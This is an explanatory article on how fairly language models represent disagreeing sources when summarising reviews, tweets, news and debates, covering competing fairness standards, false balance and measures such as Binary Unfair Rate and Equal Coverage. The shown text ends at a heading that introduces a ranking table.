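# How fairly language models represent their sources when summarising news, reviews and dialogue

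## What is a fair summary of sources that disagree?

A fair summary of several sources accurately reports what they say, including where they disagree and roughly how many take each side. People increasingly use language models to summarise sources. A language model is a program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece is likely to come next. The user gives the model a text prompt, usually an instruction ("summarise these reviews") followed by the material itself. Online shops summarise customer reviews this way, and readers summarise articles about the same event.

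Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a small example of how a summary can favour one side in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. They gave four customer reviews of a chair to text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Two reviewers liked the chair. One called it a good, cheap chair for starting a home shop, and the other, a caregiver, found that it helped with grooming. The other two reviewers disliked it. One wrote that it looked nice but made the whole room smell. The other had ordered a red chair but received one closer to neon orange, with an unstable footrest and poor quality overall, and lost money on shipping when returning it. The model's summary opened by calling the chair a good option overall for a home shop, then covered its price and its usefulness to caregivers and elderly people, and ended with two short remarks about the smell and the quality.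 It did not mention the colour, the footrest or the shipping.

The summary fails in three ways. It over-weights the praise, which comes first and takes up most of the words, although the reviewers split two against two. It omits several complaints. Misstatement, which means including a source but getting its position wrong, is less pronounced here. Half the reviewers would reject the "overall" verdict, and the summary says "some reviewers" questioned the quality when only one did so in plain words. Each failure needs a different check. Counting sentences will reveal over-weighting. To find an omission, somebody has to list the points in the reviews and look for each one in the summary. Counting can't detect misstatement, because a summary could give each side exactly half its length and still reverse one side's position.

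Most research on the subject looks at groups of sources. A source is one input to the summary, such as a review, an article, a post or one speaker's contributions to a debate. A group is all the sources that share a label, such as negative reviews or left-leaning articles. A group is underrepresented if it gets less of the summary than some standard of fairness requires. Researchers disagree about which standard to use.

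### One source or many, copying or rewriting

A writer summarising a single article mostly has to decide what matters. With several articles, *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) points out, the writer must also choose content across the sources and deal with conflicts between them. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, use film reviews as a simple example. If most critics hated a film, the summary should report that they did. If critics were divided, it should report the division and the main points on each side. Removing most of the negative reviews should make the summary more positive.

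Their more serious example is medicine, where trials of the same treatment often conflict and a summary has to reflect the balance of evidence. Counting the trials for and against a treatment isn't enough, because the count leaves out the quality of the evidence. For example, one human-written review in their data, covering two small trials of ibuprofen for children's migraine, reports that the drug appears to help but that the evidence is of low quality.

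DeYoung and colleagues needed several attempts to get GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) to combine a film's reviews into one summary. When they first asked for a summary, it summarised each review separately. Telling it to use the reviewers' own language made almost no difference. The output improved when they added a worked example and asked for an "opinionated summary", and they settled on a prompt that also told the model to use its own words.

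Summarising programs are much older than language models. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) traces them back to the 1950s and divides them mainly into extractive programs, which copy sentences from the sources, and abstractive programs, which write new ones. The survey includes a summary of each kind for a news story about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda. The extractive summary is three sentences copied whole, the first of which reads like a photo caption, while the abstractive one combines facts from different paragraphs into a single sentence. Copied sentences are faithful to the original but can be repetitive and disjointed, whereas rewritten ones flow better but may contain claims that no source made.

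Fairness is easier to measure when a summary copies sentences from its sources than when it rewrites them. Each copied sentence comes from one source, so anyone can count how many came from each group. A rewritten sentence such as "reviewers liked the price" may draw on one review or six, possibly from both groups. Language models mostly rewrite, so researchers have had to find substitutes for this count.

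### What came before language models

Concern about fairness dates from the extractive period. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, ran eight summarising programs on three collections of tweets and had each program pick 50. The collections were about the allergy drug Claritin, the 2016 US presidential election and the MeToo movement. They credit an earlier paper of their own with raising the problem for text.

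On measures such as the number of informative words, the groups' tweets were about equally good, so quality was not a reason to choose one group's tweets over another's. Their content differed sharply, so it mattered whose tweets the program chose. For example, women tweeting about Claritin mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations, and men did not.

The selections often failed to match the input. Men had written 38% of the Claritin tweets, but five of the eight programs gave them a smaller share, in one case 30%. Neutral tweets made up 7% of the election collection, but one program chose none of them and two others chose only one out of 50. Dash and colleagues conclude that minority groups were under-represented in most cases. These two results fit that conclusion, but others in their tables do not. In the MeToo collection, women had written 56% of the tweets, and five programs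 picked more tweets by men. Four programs also under-represented pro-Republican tweets, the largest group in the election data. None of the programs considered who had written each tweet, and the skew could favour either larger or smaller groups.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) later found a similar weakness in language models. When summarising 1,000 opinions on a public question, every model it tested represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the views of others.

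### Rival standards

Calling any of these selections unfair requires a standard, and Dash and colleagues set out two. The proportional standard requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the input, while the equal-share standard gives every group the same share whatever its size. They also borrowed a looser version of the proportional standard from US employment practice, under which a group suffers an adverse impact only if its tweets are selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. They declined to say which standard was best because different uses may need different ones.

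Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that the proportional standard ignores repetition. If two-thirds of the reviews are positive and make the same couple of points, a summary can match that proportion only by repeating itself or by dropping negative points that appear in just one review. They propose equal coverage instead. A source's coverage is the share of the summary that the source supports, and a summary is fair if average coverage is the same for every group of sources. One sentence praising a hotel's view then counts towards the coverage of every review that praised it.

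A fourth, simpler demand is that the summary mention every view at least once. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) apply a similar standard in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. Earlier work on summarising news had mostly gathered what all the sources agreed on, but they asked models to collect what differed among ten articles on one event. GPT-4 covered less than 40% of these differences on average.

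These standards conflict. Suppose twelve guests review a hotel, and each makes one point. Eight are happy, with four praising the view and four the breakfast. The other four are unhappy, each for a different reason: noise, a broken lift, bad wifi and slow check-in. Here are three possible summaries, with one sentence for each point.

| Points in the summary | Proportional | Equal-share | Equal coverage | Every view |
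|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, breakfast, noise | Yes | No | No | No |
| View, breakfast, noise, lift | No | Yes | No | No |
| All six points | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first summary is two-thirds positive, like the reviews, but includes nothing from three of the four unhappy guests. The second gives equal space to praise and complaints but still omits two complaints. In the third, every guest supports exactly one of the six sentences, so coverage is equal, but there are twice as many complaints as compliments about a hotel that most guests liked. A summary can also have equal coverage and still leave things out. For example, one that mentioned only the view, the noise and the lift would represent half of the happy guests and half of the unhappy ones.

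Part of this conflict comes from using the length of text given to a view to represent how many people hold it. Li and colleagues point out that a model which writes its own sentences can use words like "most" and "a few". The summary "Most guests were happy and praised the view or the breakfast; one guest each complained about noise, the lift, the wifi and check-in" mentions every view and shows how the guests were divided. A measure that only counts words per group would give it a lower score because so much of its text is about complaints. For a hotel, at least, it looks like a better summary than any of the three in the table.

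The standard that suits a task depends on what the reader wants from the summary. Zhang and colleagues use the proportional standard in their experiments because a summary is supposed to shorten the original without changing its make-up. But they let users set any target, and they accept that for everyday product reviews it may be enough for each group to appear at all. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) work on yes-or-no questions, such as whether law school is worth it. They give priority to an equal split because someone deciding such a question needs the arguments on both sides more than a count of web pages for each. They also track what share of the documents the summary cites. They call the equal split "fairness" and the match with the input "faithfulness". Zhang and colleagues, by default, call a summary fair when it matches the input, so two papers that both report a "fairer"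 system can be describing opposite changes.

The fairness of a summary also depends on which groups are compared. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) showed six readers a series of 15-tweet summaries, ranging from wholly one-sided to evenly balanced. The readers did not know who had written the tweets. For election tweets, their fairness judgements tracked the balance between pro-Republican and pro-Democratic posts, which they could work out from the text. For MeToo tweets, their judgements were unrelated to the balance between men and women, and they mostly explained them by how opinions were represented. Six people aged 18 to 30 are weak evidence for a general rule about readers, but the result gives some reason to doubt that readers will find a summary fair if it has the right mix of authors but leaves out what some of them thought.

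### When one side is wrong

All four standards treat the sources as deserving a hearing, but sometimes one side is wrong. Journalists call the danger false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. On this account, writers should present both sides for opinions and interpretations, but not for facts that anyone can check. Balepur and colleagues likewise restrict their equal split to questions where both answers are defensible, and give "Is the earth flat?" as an example of a question to exclude.

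False balance can mislead readers even when they can see the true numbers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review. Some participants also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them. They distinguished less sharply than people who saw only the counts between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics. The effect was modest in two runs and larger in a third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. In a further study, which used statements on economic policy and the views of a panel of economists, seeing a comment from each side made people less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy,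 even on questions where nearly all of them agreed.

This is a problem for the hotel solution above, because "most" and "a few" are less precise than Koehler's counts, and the counts did not fully undo the effect of one vivid quotation per side. Koehler discusses a remedy that several broadcasters recommend, which is to present both views and say where the weight of evidence lies. The experiments suggest that this helps less than its supporters hope, but not that leaving the numbers out would be any better.

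A reader may still need to know what the sources said, whoever is right. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) study how Wikipedia's language editions describe contested battles and annexations, and argue that a disagreement over facts is itself worth reporting. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a summary should give both figures and say whose they are, because an average would misrepresent both sources. Creanga and colleagues concede that where one account is demonstrably pseudohistorical, a summary needs fact-checking as well as attribution.

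This reply seems right but incomplete. "Source A claims that the earth is flat" can be an accurate sentence, and a summary that dropped the claim without saying so would misreport its sources. But attribution does not settle how much room the claim should get, or whether to add that it is false. The objection is most serious for the equal-share standard, which can give half the summary to a single fringe source. The proportional standard avoids the problem only if the mix of sources happens to reflect the state of the evidence, which is not guaranteed.

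### Which sources to read

Choosing sources is a separate problem from representing them fairly. Creanga and colleagues note that an article can use neutral wording throughout and still be heavily slanted by its bibliography. They examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, and found only two sources that more than one edition used. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account and about 2% supported the Hungarian one.

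A model that summarised the Romanian article's sources in exact proportion would produce an almost wholly Romanian account of the battle. The summary would be fair to those sources, but a reader who wanted both nations' versions would get only one. Chatbots that search the web before answering both pick the articles and condense them, so they can choose a one-sided set of sources or summarise the chosen ones unfairly.

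## How is the balance of a summary measured?

A simple count works when a summary copies sentences from its sources. For other summaries, researchers use two main kinds of measures. Share-based measures divide the summary among the groups and compare each group's share of the summary with its share of the input. Coverage-based measures calculate how much of the summary each source supports, then compare the groups' averages.

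The same summary can be fair by one type of measure and unfair by the other. For example, eight buyers write equally long reviews of a kettle. Six are happy, and all six write that it boils fast. Of the two unhappy buyers, one writes that the lid sticks and the other that the cord is too short. A model summarises the reviews in three equally long sentences, one for each point. By the main share-based measure, this summary is unfair to the happy buyers, who wrote three quarters of the reviews but get only a third of the summary. By the main coverage-based measure, it is perfectly fair because it includes every reviewer's point.

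### Dividing a summary among the groups

Zhang and colleagues designed their share-based measures for summaries that a model writes in its own words. Every review, tweet or speech carries a label, so a program can calculate the input shares by adding up the words in each group and dividing by the total. Because it counts words rather than people, a group that writes long reviews gets a larger input share than its number of reviewers would suggest. The summary shares are harder to calculate, and Zhang and colleagues estimate them in three ways.

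The simplest measure is word matching, which Zhang and colleagues call N-gramScore. A program looks for each word of the summary in each group's text and credits it to every group that used it. If happy and unhappy buyers both wrote "good", both groups get credit. Longer phrases would be better evidence of where a sentence came from, but when the researchers matched two or three words at a time, more than 80% of the samples had no overlap between summary and sources.

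Word matching works on text of any length, but it is less accurate when groups share vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues took 100 sets of tweets about Claritin and replaced each summary with five tweets by men. Word matching scored these wholly one-sided summaries as less unfair than the other two methods did, because women had used many of the same words. It also ignores how a sentence uses its words, so "The lid never sticks" would count towards representing a buyer who complained that the lid sticks.

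The other two methods, BERTScore and BARTScore, compare meanings. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and checks how closely the words of two texts match. BARTScore uses a language model named BART to estimate how probable the summary is, given a group's text. Either way, each group k ends up with one score, sₖ, for the match between its pooled text and the summary. These scores are not shares and don't add up to 1, so Zhang and colleagues convert them with a standard formula called softmax:

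qₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here qₖ is the group's share of the summary, the sum runs over all the groups, and T, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in scores affect the shares. If two groups' scores differ by 0.1, their shares are about 52% and 48% with T = 1, but about 73% and 27% with T = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 because it brought the BARTScore shares closest to those that human annotators had worked out. The choice is reasonable, but a share of 73% on this method doesn't mean that 73% of the summary came from that group.

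*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) measures balance without matching. It studies summaries of news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and uses a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, to label each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right. The gap between the largest and smallest shares measures how far the summary departs from the equal-share standard. For the proportional standard, the paper runs the classifier on the whole summary and treats its confidence in each label as that label's share. It then computes the Wasserstein distance, which is how much would have to move between the labels to reproduce the mix in the input.

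A classifier's confidence that a text leans left is an odd stand-in for the share of the text that leans left, since the classifier can be 70% sure without that share being 70%. The labels also depend on a sentence's wording, not its source. If only right-leaning outlets reported a fact and the summarising model worded it neutrally, the sentence may be labelled centrist.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi add three measures that don't use political labels. The first is the percentage of sentences with a neutral tone. The second is the fraction of the people, places and organisations in the articles that also appear in the summary. The third takes the two names that come up most often and compares the sentiment towards them in the summary and in the articles.

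### From shares to scores

Write pₖ for group k's share of the input and qₖ, as before, for its share of the summary. Zhang and colleagues call a group underrepresented if

qₖ < τ × pₖ

where τ (tau), the tolerance, is a number between 0 and 1. If this is true of even one group, the summary is unfair. The Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries that are unfair in this sense.

In the kettle example, the happy buyers have an input share of 3/4 and a summary share of 1/3, while the unhappy ones have 1/4 and 2/3. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.8 unless they state otherwise. The happy buyers therefore need at least 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 of the summary, but they have only 0.33, so the summary is unfair.

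A higher "tolerance" (τ) is stricter, despite the name. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.8 or more for material such as the opinions of two political parties. If each group only has to appear, they suggest τ = 0. Taken literally, that setting would pass even a summary that leaves a group out entirely, because no share is smaller than zero. A very small positive τ would require each group to appear.

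The figure of 0.8 comes from the US hiring rule that Dash and colleagues applied to tweets. That rule compares a group's selection rate with that of the most favoured group, whereas BUR uses a more lenient comparison, between the group's share of the summary and its share of the input. In Dash and colleagues' Claritin data, for instance, men wrote 38% of the tweets and got 16 of the 50 places, or 32%, in a summary made by the program LexRank. That is 84% of their input share, so LexRank would pass BUR's test, but it fails the hiring rule because it selected men's tweets at only 77% of the rate at which it selected women's.

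In the guidelines that contain the hiring rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also warns that a large difference may mean little when the numbers are small (EEOC, 2024). BUR makes no allowance for small numbers, though they are normal in summaries. If a summary contains three facts, each from a single group, a group's share can only be none, a third, two-thirds or all.

BUR doesn't distinguish a near miss from a gross imbalance. For that, Zhang and colleagues use the Unfair Error Rate (UER), the average shortfall across the K groups:

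UER = (1/K) × Σₖ max(0, pₖ − qₖ)

The "max" stops one group's surplus from cancelling out another's shortfall. The happy kettle buyers fall short by 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12 and the unhappy ones by nothing, so UER is half of 5/12, or about 0.21. Zhang and colleagues report UER as a percentage, here about 21%.

Having more groups tends to raise BUR and lower UER. Each extra group gives a summary another chance to fail BUR's test, whereas UER divides the total shortfall by the number of groups, K. The same total shortfall of 5/12 would give a UER of only 8 in a dataset with five groups. A dataset with many groups can therefore have a very high BUR and a low UER, and neither score can be compared with the same score from a dataset with two groups.

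Since people will disagree about the right tolerance, Zhang and colleagues also compute the area under the tolerance curve (AUC), which is the average BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1:

AUC = ∫₀¹ BUR(τ) dτ

In practice, the integral is approximated by averaging over ten evenly spaced tolerances. For a single summary, the AUC is the fraction of its input share that the most underrepresented group has lost. Happy buyers make up 3/4 of the input but only 1/3 of the summary, so they received 4/9 of their input share. The summary therefore passes at every tolerance up to 4/9 and fails at every higher one, which gives an AUC of 5/9, or about 0.56.

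Their last score, second-order fairness, measures whether some groups fall short more than others. If uₖ is group k's shortfall and ū is the average shortfall, then

SOF = (1/K) × Σₖ |uₖ − ū|

In a single summary with two groups, only one group can fall short, so SOF always equals UER (both are 5/24 for the kettle) and adds nothing. SOF becomes informative only after averaging each group's shortfalls over many summaries. Zhang and colleagues evidently did this, because they report a UER of 7.5 and an SOF of 0.17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Claritin tweets, where the two groups are men and women. If so, both groups must have fallen short about equally often and by similar amounts.

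These scores agree only partly. On the Claritin data, BUR has a correlation of 0.56 with UER, 0.44 with AUC and only 0.08 with SOF, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues call the first two correlations high, but "moderate" seems more accurate. A system that does well on one score may therefore not do well on another.

### Checking each source against each fact

The kettle summary fails the share-based test because the six happy buyers all made the same point. Li and colleagues raised this problem of repetition against the proportional standard. Under their score, Equal Coverage, one sentence about boiling fast covers all six buyers.

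Li and colleagues first use GPT-3.5 to split the summary into single facts, because a long sentence may combine points from several sources. In one example they show it, a summary says that Mike Pence won the 2016 vice-presidential debate through his calm demeanour and strong debating skills. This becomes three facts: that Pence won, that he won with his calm demeanour, and that he won with his debating skills. GPT-3.5 also removes phrases such as "the articles say".

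Next, a program removes duplicates using an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text supports the truth of another. If two facts each support the other with a probability above 0.95, the program keeps only one of them. It keeps all three facts about Pence, because the statement that he won doesn't imply that he was calm. A detailed claim can therefore have more weight in the score than a plain one.

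The program then checks every remaining fact against every source. It splits each source into chunks of up to 100 words, uses the entailment model to estimate how likely each chunk is to support the fact, and keeps the highest estimate. Li and colleagues chose this length by testing several. With 100-word chunks, the model found a source for 88% of the facts in GPT-3.5's summaries, compared with 80% with single sentences and 72% with 400-word chunks. They reasoned that language models seldom invent facts when summarising, so the best chunk length is the one that finds a source most often.

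A source's coverage, cᵢ, is the average of these probabilities over all the facts in the summary. Averaging again gives the coverage of each group, c̄ₖ, and the coverage of all the sources together, c̄. Equal Coverage is the average distance between the two:

EC = (1/K) × Σₖ |c̄ₖ − c̄|

An Equal Coverage score of 0 is perfectly fair, and higher scores are worse. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, each kettle buyer, happy or unhappy, supports one of the three facts. Coverage is then 1/3 for both groups, so Equal Coverage is 0.

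The table compares this summary with one that would satisfy the share-based test. The alternative praises the kettle three times in different words, and its only complaint is about the lid. The duplicate check reduces it to two facts, so every happy buyer supports half of it. One unhappy buyer also supports half, but the other supports none, so the average for the unhappy buyers is 1/4.

| Summary | Happy buyers' share (input: 75%) | BUR test | UER | Coverage, happy and unhappy | Equal Coverage |
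|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boils fast; lid sticks; cord too short | 33% | Unfair | 0.21 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0 |
| Boils fast; heats quickly; ready in no time; lid sticks | 75% | Fair | 0 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.125 |

Most shoppers would presumably prefer the summary in the top row, which is a strong argument for measuring coverage. But the argument depends on the six happy buyers repeating the same praise. If each had praised something different, a summary with one compliment and two complaints would cover them badly, and Equal Coverage would show it.

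With two groups, Equal Coverage is half the gap between the groups' coverage, regardless of group size. A score of 0.125 therefore means that the average source in one group supports 25 percentage points more of the summary than the average source in the other.

Equal Coverage compares groups only with each other, so a summary that covers every group equally badly can score well. No single review supports the sentence "Buyers mentioned various aspects of the kettle", so coverage would be close to zero for every group and Equal Coverage would be nearly perfect. A summary that a model made up would score well for the same reason. Neither family of measures checks the words that tell a reader how many people hold a view. The formulas have no term for the mistake of crediting "most buyers" with the complaint about the lid.

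### Small tilts in the same direction

A system can pass on every summary and still favour one side overall. Suppose half the reviews of every product are negative, and the system always gives them 55% of the summary. The positive reviews get 45%, which is 90% of their share of the input. Every summary passes at a tolerance of 0.8, so BUR is zero, but a customer who reads a hundred of them is pushed slightly against buying each time.

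Averaging Equal Coverage over many summaries doesn't solve this, because the score discards the direction of each imbalance. Li and colleagues therefore added Coverage Parity, a score for a whole system. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, write both measures in terms of one quantity, a source's coverage minus the average coverage of all the sources for that summary:

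dᵢ = cᵢ − c̄

For Equal Coverage, they average dᵢ within each group for one summary and drop the minus signs straight away. For Coverage Parity, they first pool the values from all the summaries, average them within each group, and only then drop the minus signs:

CP = (1/K) × Σₖ |average of dᵢ over all sources in group k, across all summaries|

Two systems might each summarise 100 products, each with four positive and four negative reviews. The first system always gives the negative reviews 10 percentage points more coverage than the positive ones. The second does this for half the products and the reverse for the other half. Both have an average Equal Coverage of 0.05, but Coverage Parity is 0.05 for the first and 0 for the second, whose errors cancel out. Coverage Parity drops the sign of each group's average, but that sign shows which group the system favours.

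Coverage Parity can't replace Equal Coverage, since a system that produced very lopsided summaries in both directions could also score 0. It also depends on the choice of test data. A system that favours the majority side will look biased towards praise if most products in the test have mainly positive reviews. Li and colleagues guard against this by choosing inputs so that each group is the majority in an equal number of them.

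Both scores also work for sources that don't fall into two groups. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) apply them to the answers of AI search engines. For Equal Coverage, they treat each cited web page as its own group, and for Coverage Parity, they group the pages by features such as length or type of website.

Their study also found a weakness in keeping only the best chunk. A longer page has more chunks and so more chances of a match, true or false. If an unrelated chunk were wrongly counted as support one time in twenty, a page with one chunk would get false credit for 5% of the facts and a page with ten chunks for about 40%. On a subsample of the answers from GPT-4o mini with web search, pages under 200 words had coverage 14.8 points below average. When Huang, Goyal and colleagues averaged over the chunks instead of taking the best one, the same pages were 1.8 points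 above average. For Google's AI Overviews, the shortfall shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

Averaging isn't neutral either, because most of a long page will be unrelated to any given fact. This hardly affects the reviews and tweets that Li and colleagues use, which average 40 words or fewer and normally fit into one chunk. Their news articles run to several chunks, but the groups differ in length by only 19 words on average in one dataset, where articles average 436 words, and by 35 in the other, where they average 240.

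### The test data and the models

Zhang and colleagues assembled six existing datasets into a benchmark, a standard set of test material, called PerspectiveSumm. It contains nearly 7,800 inputs.

| Dataset | Sources | Groups | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | Tweets about an allergy drug | Men, women | 1,350 |
| US Election | Tweets from the 2016 campaign | Pro-Republican, pro-Democratic, neutral | 1,350 |
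| Yelp | Eight reviews of a business | Positive, neutral, negative | 1,500 |
| Amazon | Eight reviews of a product | One to five stars | 1,500 |
| Supreme Court | Segments of oral arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 665 |
| Intelligence Squared | Segments of public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 1,421 |

The labels vary in quality. Amazon reviewers chose their own star ratings, but a program predicted the sentiment of the Yelp reviews. Zhang and colleagues drew tweets at random in fixed ratios, for example of men's to women's, and combined them into one input. This lets them test how the ratio affects the summary, but they concede that the mixtures may not resemble what people post. In the court and debate transcripts, each speaker is a separate group.

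They tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier. Three were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Another four were Alpaca, which is a version of Meta's original Llama with further training, and Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude Instant. The prompt asked for a short text with the salient information and did not mention fairness. For most models, the published scores are averages over word matching, BERTScore and BARTScore. Claude Instant's scores come from word matching alone, because it could take in whole transcripts, which are too long for BERTScore and BARTScore.

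Li and colleagues used five datasets with 300 inputs each.

| Dataset | Sources per input | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 product reviews | Positive, neutral, negative |
| MITweet | 20 tweets on a political topic | Left, centre, right |
| SemEval | 30 tweets (20 in the paper's appendix) about a person or issue | For, against |
| Article Bias | 4 to 8 news articles on an event | Left, centre, right |
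| News Stance | 4 to 8 news articles on a claim | For, against |

Both benchmarks include Amazon reviews but group them differently. Li and colleagues merge four and five stars into "positive" and one and two stars into "negative". Zhang and colleagues treat each of the five ratings as a separate group, so if only one of eight reviews has three stars, about a tenth of the summary must go to that review to meet BUR's test.

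News Stance is unusual because its sources disagree about whether something happened. One input covers the claim that the singer Robert Plant tore up a contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some articles repeat the story, while another reports that his publicist called it "rubbish". At most one side can be right, but a summary still needs to cover both equally to get a perfect score. The prompt for this dataset also prohibited naming the source of any information, so the summaries could not handle the disagreement by reporting who said what.

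The benchmark covers thirteen language models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 in two, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 2 in two sizes, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. For comparison, Li and colleagues included three older systems built specifically for summarising: COOP for the product reviews, and PEGASUS and PRIMERA for everything else. They asked for summaries of about 100 words for the news articles and 50 for the reviews and tweets.

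Raw Equal Coverage scores have no natural scale, so Li and colleagues also estimated the lowest and highest scores possible on each dataset. They used a program that built summaries by copying sentences from the sources, choosing each one to make the score as low or as high as possible. Scores ranged from 0.017 to 0.251 on the Amazon reviews, but only from 0.003 to 0.072 on the SemEval tweets. A score of 0.07 would be unremarkable for the reviews but close to the least fair score estimated for the tweets.

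The "overall" score is the average of a model's scores on the datasets, after the scores on each dataset are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is useful for ranking the models in the study, but it is relative, because adding or removing one very unfair model could change the scores of all the others.

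## Can the measures be trusted?

Researchers have tested the share-based and coverage-based measures against human judgement only a few times, and on small samples. The tests show that the measures can detect gross imbalance, but not that any of them can reliably identify the fairer of two ordinary summaries. The two types of measure often rank such summaries differently.

### Tests against human counts

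Zhang and colleagues asked four people with experience in summarisation to check summaries of 20 sets of Claritin tweets, 20 sets of Yelp reviews and 10 debate segments. The annotators split each summary into facts and noted which groups' text supported each fact. A program then used these notes to calculate each group's share. In a pilot, the annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

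For GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of the Claritin tweets, the BARTScore shares had a correlation of about 0.91 with the human shares. This is the best evidence for the share-based approach, but it has three weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues had used these same counts to set the softmax temperature, and they report no check on fresh data. The result covers only one model and one dataset with two groups. The proportion of tweets by men also varied from input to input. If both sets of shares followed that proportion, they would correlate strongly even if BARTScore missed every departure from it in the summaries, and only those departures matter for fairness.

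In a second check, Zhang and colleagues compared their artificial all-male summaries with selections of tweets that had the same mix as the input. All three matching methods gave the proportional selections clearly better scores. The methods can therefore recognise an extreme imbalance in copied text, but language models mostly rewrite their sources, and their imbalances are usually smaller.

The three methods often disagree on real summaries. Word matching classed 20% of GPT-4's Yelp summaries as unfair, BERTScore 37% and BARTScore 61%. The headline figure of 39% is the average of the three. The choice of method also changes whether people or models appear fairer. By word matching, 68% of a sample of human-written Yelp summaries were unfair, compared with 21% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. By BARTScore, the figures were 56% for the human summaries and 64% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

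The annotators also rated how well each summary represented each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.41 on Randolph's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues call this high, but Li and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.42 as moderate, which seems more accurate. Under the guidelines, annotators could give the top rating only if a group kept more than about 80% of its input share, and they could consult the fact counts. The ratings therefore show how consistently people apply the proportional standard, not whether they would have chosen it.

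The ratings and the counts gave different results even though they shared a threshold. On the Claritin tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least fair of four models by the counts (82% of its summaries were unfair) and the fairest by the ratings (45%). Of GPT-4's Yelp summaries, 40% were unfair by the counts and 88% by the ratings. With about 20 summaries per model, a single summary moves a figure by roughly five points, so chance may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points. If people following the same guidelines can differ this much between two methods, agreement with human judgement is a loose standard for a program.

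### Equal Coverage against the proportional standard

Li and colleagues compared their measure, Equal Coverage, with a BARTScore version of the proportional standard. They picked 25 of GPT-3.5's summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed, and three crowd workers judged whether each summary leaned positive, leaned negative or was fair. The workers' verdicts matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional measure in 8. Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but the result is narrow. If the two measures were equally likely to match each verdict, Equal Coverage would still match at least 17 of the 25 about 5% of the time.

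The instructions also favoured Equal Coverage. Workers had to list the distinct positive and negative opinions in the reviews, work out what proportion of each the summary mentioned, and call the summary fair if the proportions were about equal. Under that rule, a point made by six buyers counts only once, so the workers' judgements were unlikely to match the proportional standard. Li and colleagues claim only that Equal Coverage aligns better with their own definition of fairness. The experiment supports that claim, but it can't show that readers share the definition.

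The workers' rule also differs somewhat from Equal Coverage, because it counts distinct opinions rather than sources. Suppose nine of ten happy buyers praise a kettle's speed and one praises its colour, while nine of ten unhappy buyers complain about the lid and one about the cord. A summary that mentions only the speed and the cord includes half of each side's distinct opinions, so it is fair under the workers' rule. But the average happy buyer's review supports 45% of the summary and the average unhappy buyer's only 5%, so it is very unfair under Equal Coverage.

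To test Coverage Parity, Li and colleagues drew 5,000 random groups of summaries from the annotated sample. Coverage Parity identified the same favoured side as the human verdicts in 95% of the groups, and second-order fairness did so in 5%. All 5,000 groups reuse the same 25 summaries, so these figures are much less informative than results from 5,000 separate tests.

Li and colleagues also asked five models for a fair summary without defining "fair", to see which measure would improve more. They describe this test as exploratory and conclude that Equal Coverage better matches how most of the models interpret fairness. Their table supports this only weakly, because Equal Coverage improved more in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset, about as many as expected by chance.

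All the coverage scores depend on the entailment model, and Li and colleagues could not measure its accuracy on reviews or tweets because they knew of no suitable test data. Instead, they recalculated the scores with two other entailment models. On the reviews and news articles, the ranking of the thirteen summarising models by Equal Coverage changed little. On the political tweets in MITweet, however, the original ranking by Coverage Parity had almost no correlation with the other two rankings (−0.13 and 0.01). All thirteen models scored between 0.003 and 0.007 on that dataset, so small errors were enough to reorder them, and the ranking is weak evidence of which model is fairest.

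### Different measures, different winners

Li and colleagues scored thirteen models with both approaches. The table gives the overall ranks of six of them, where 1 is the fairest.

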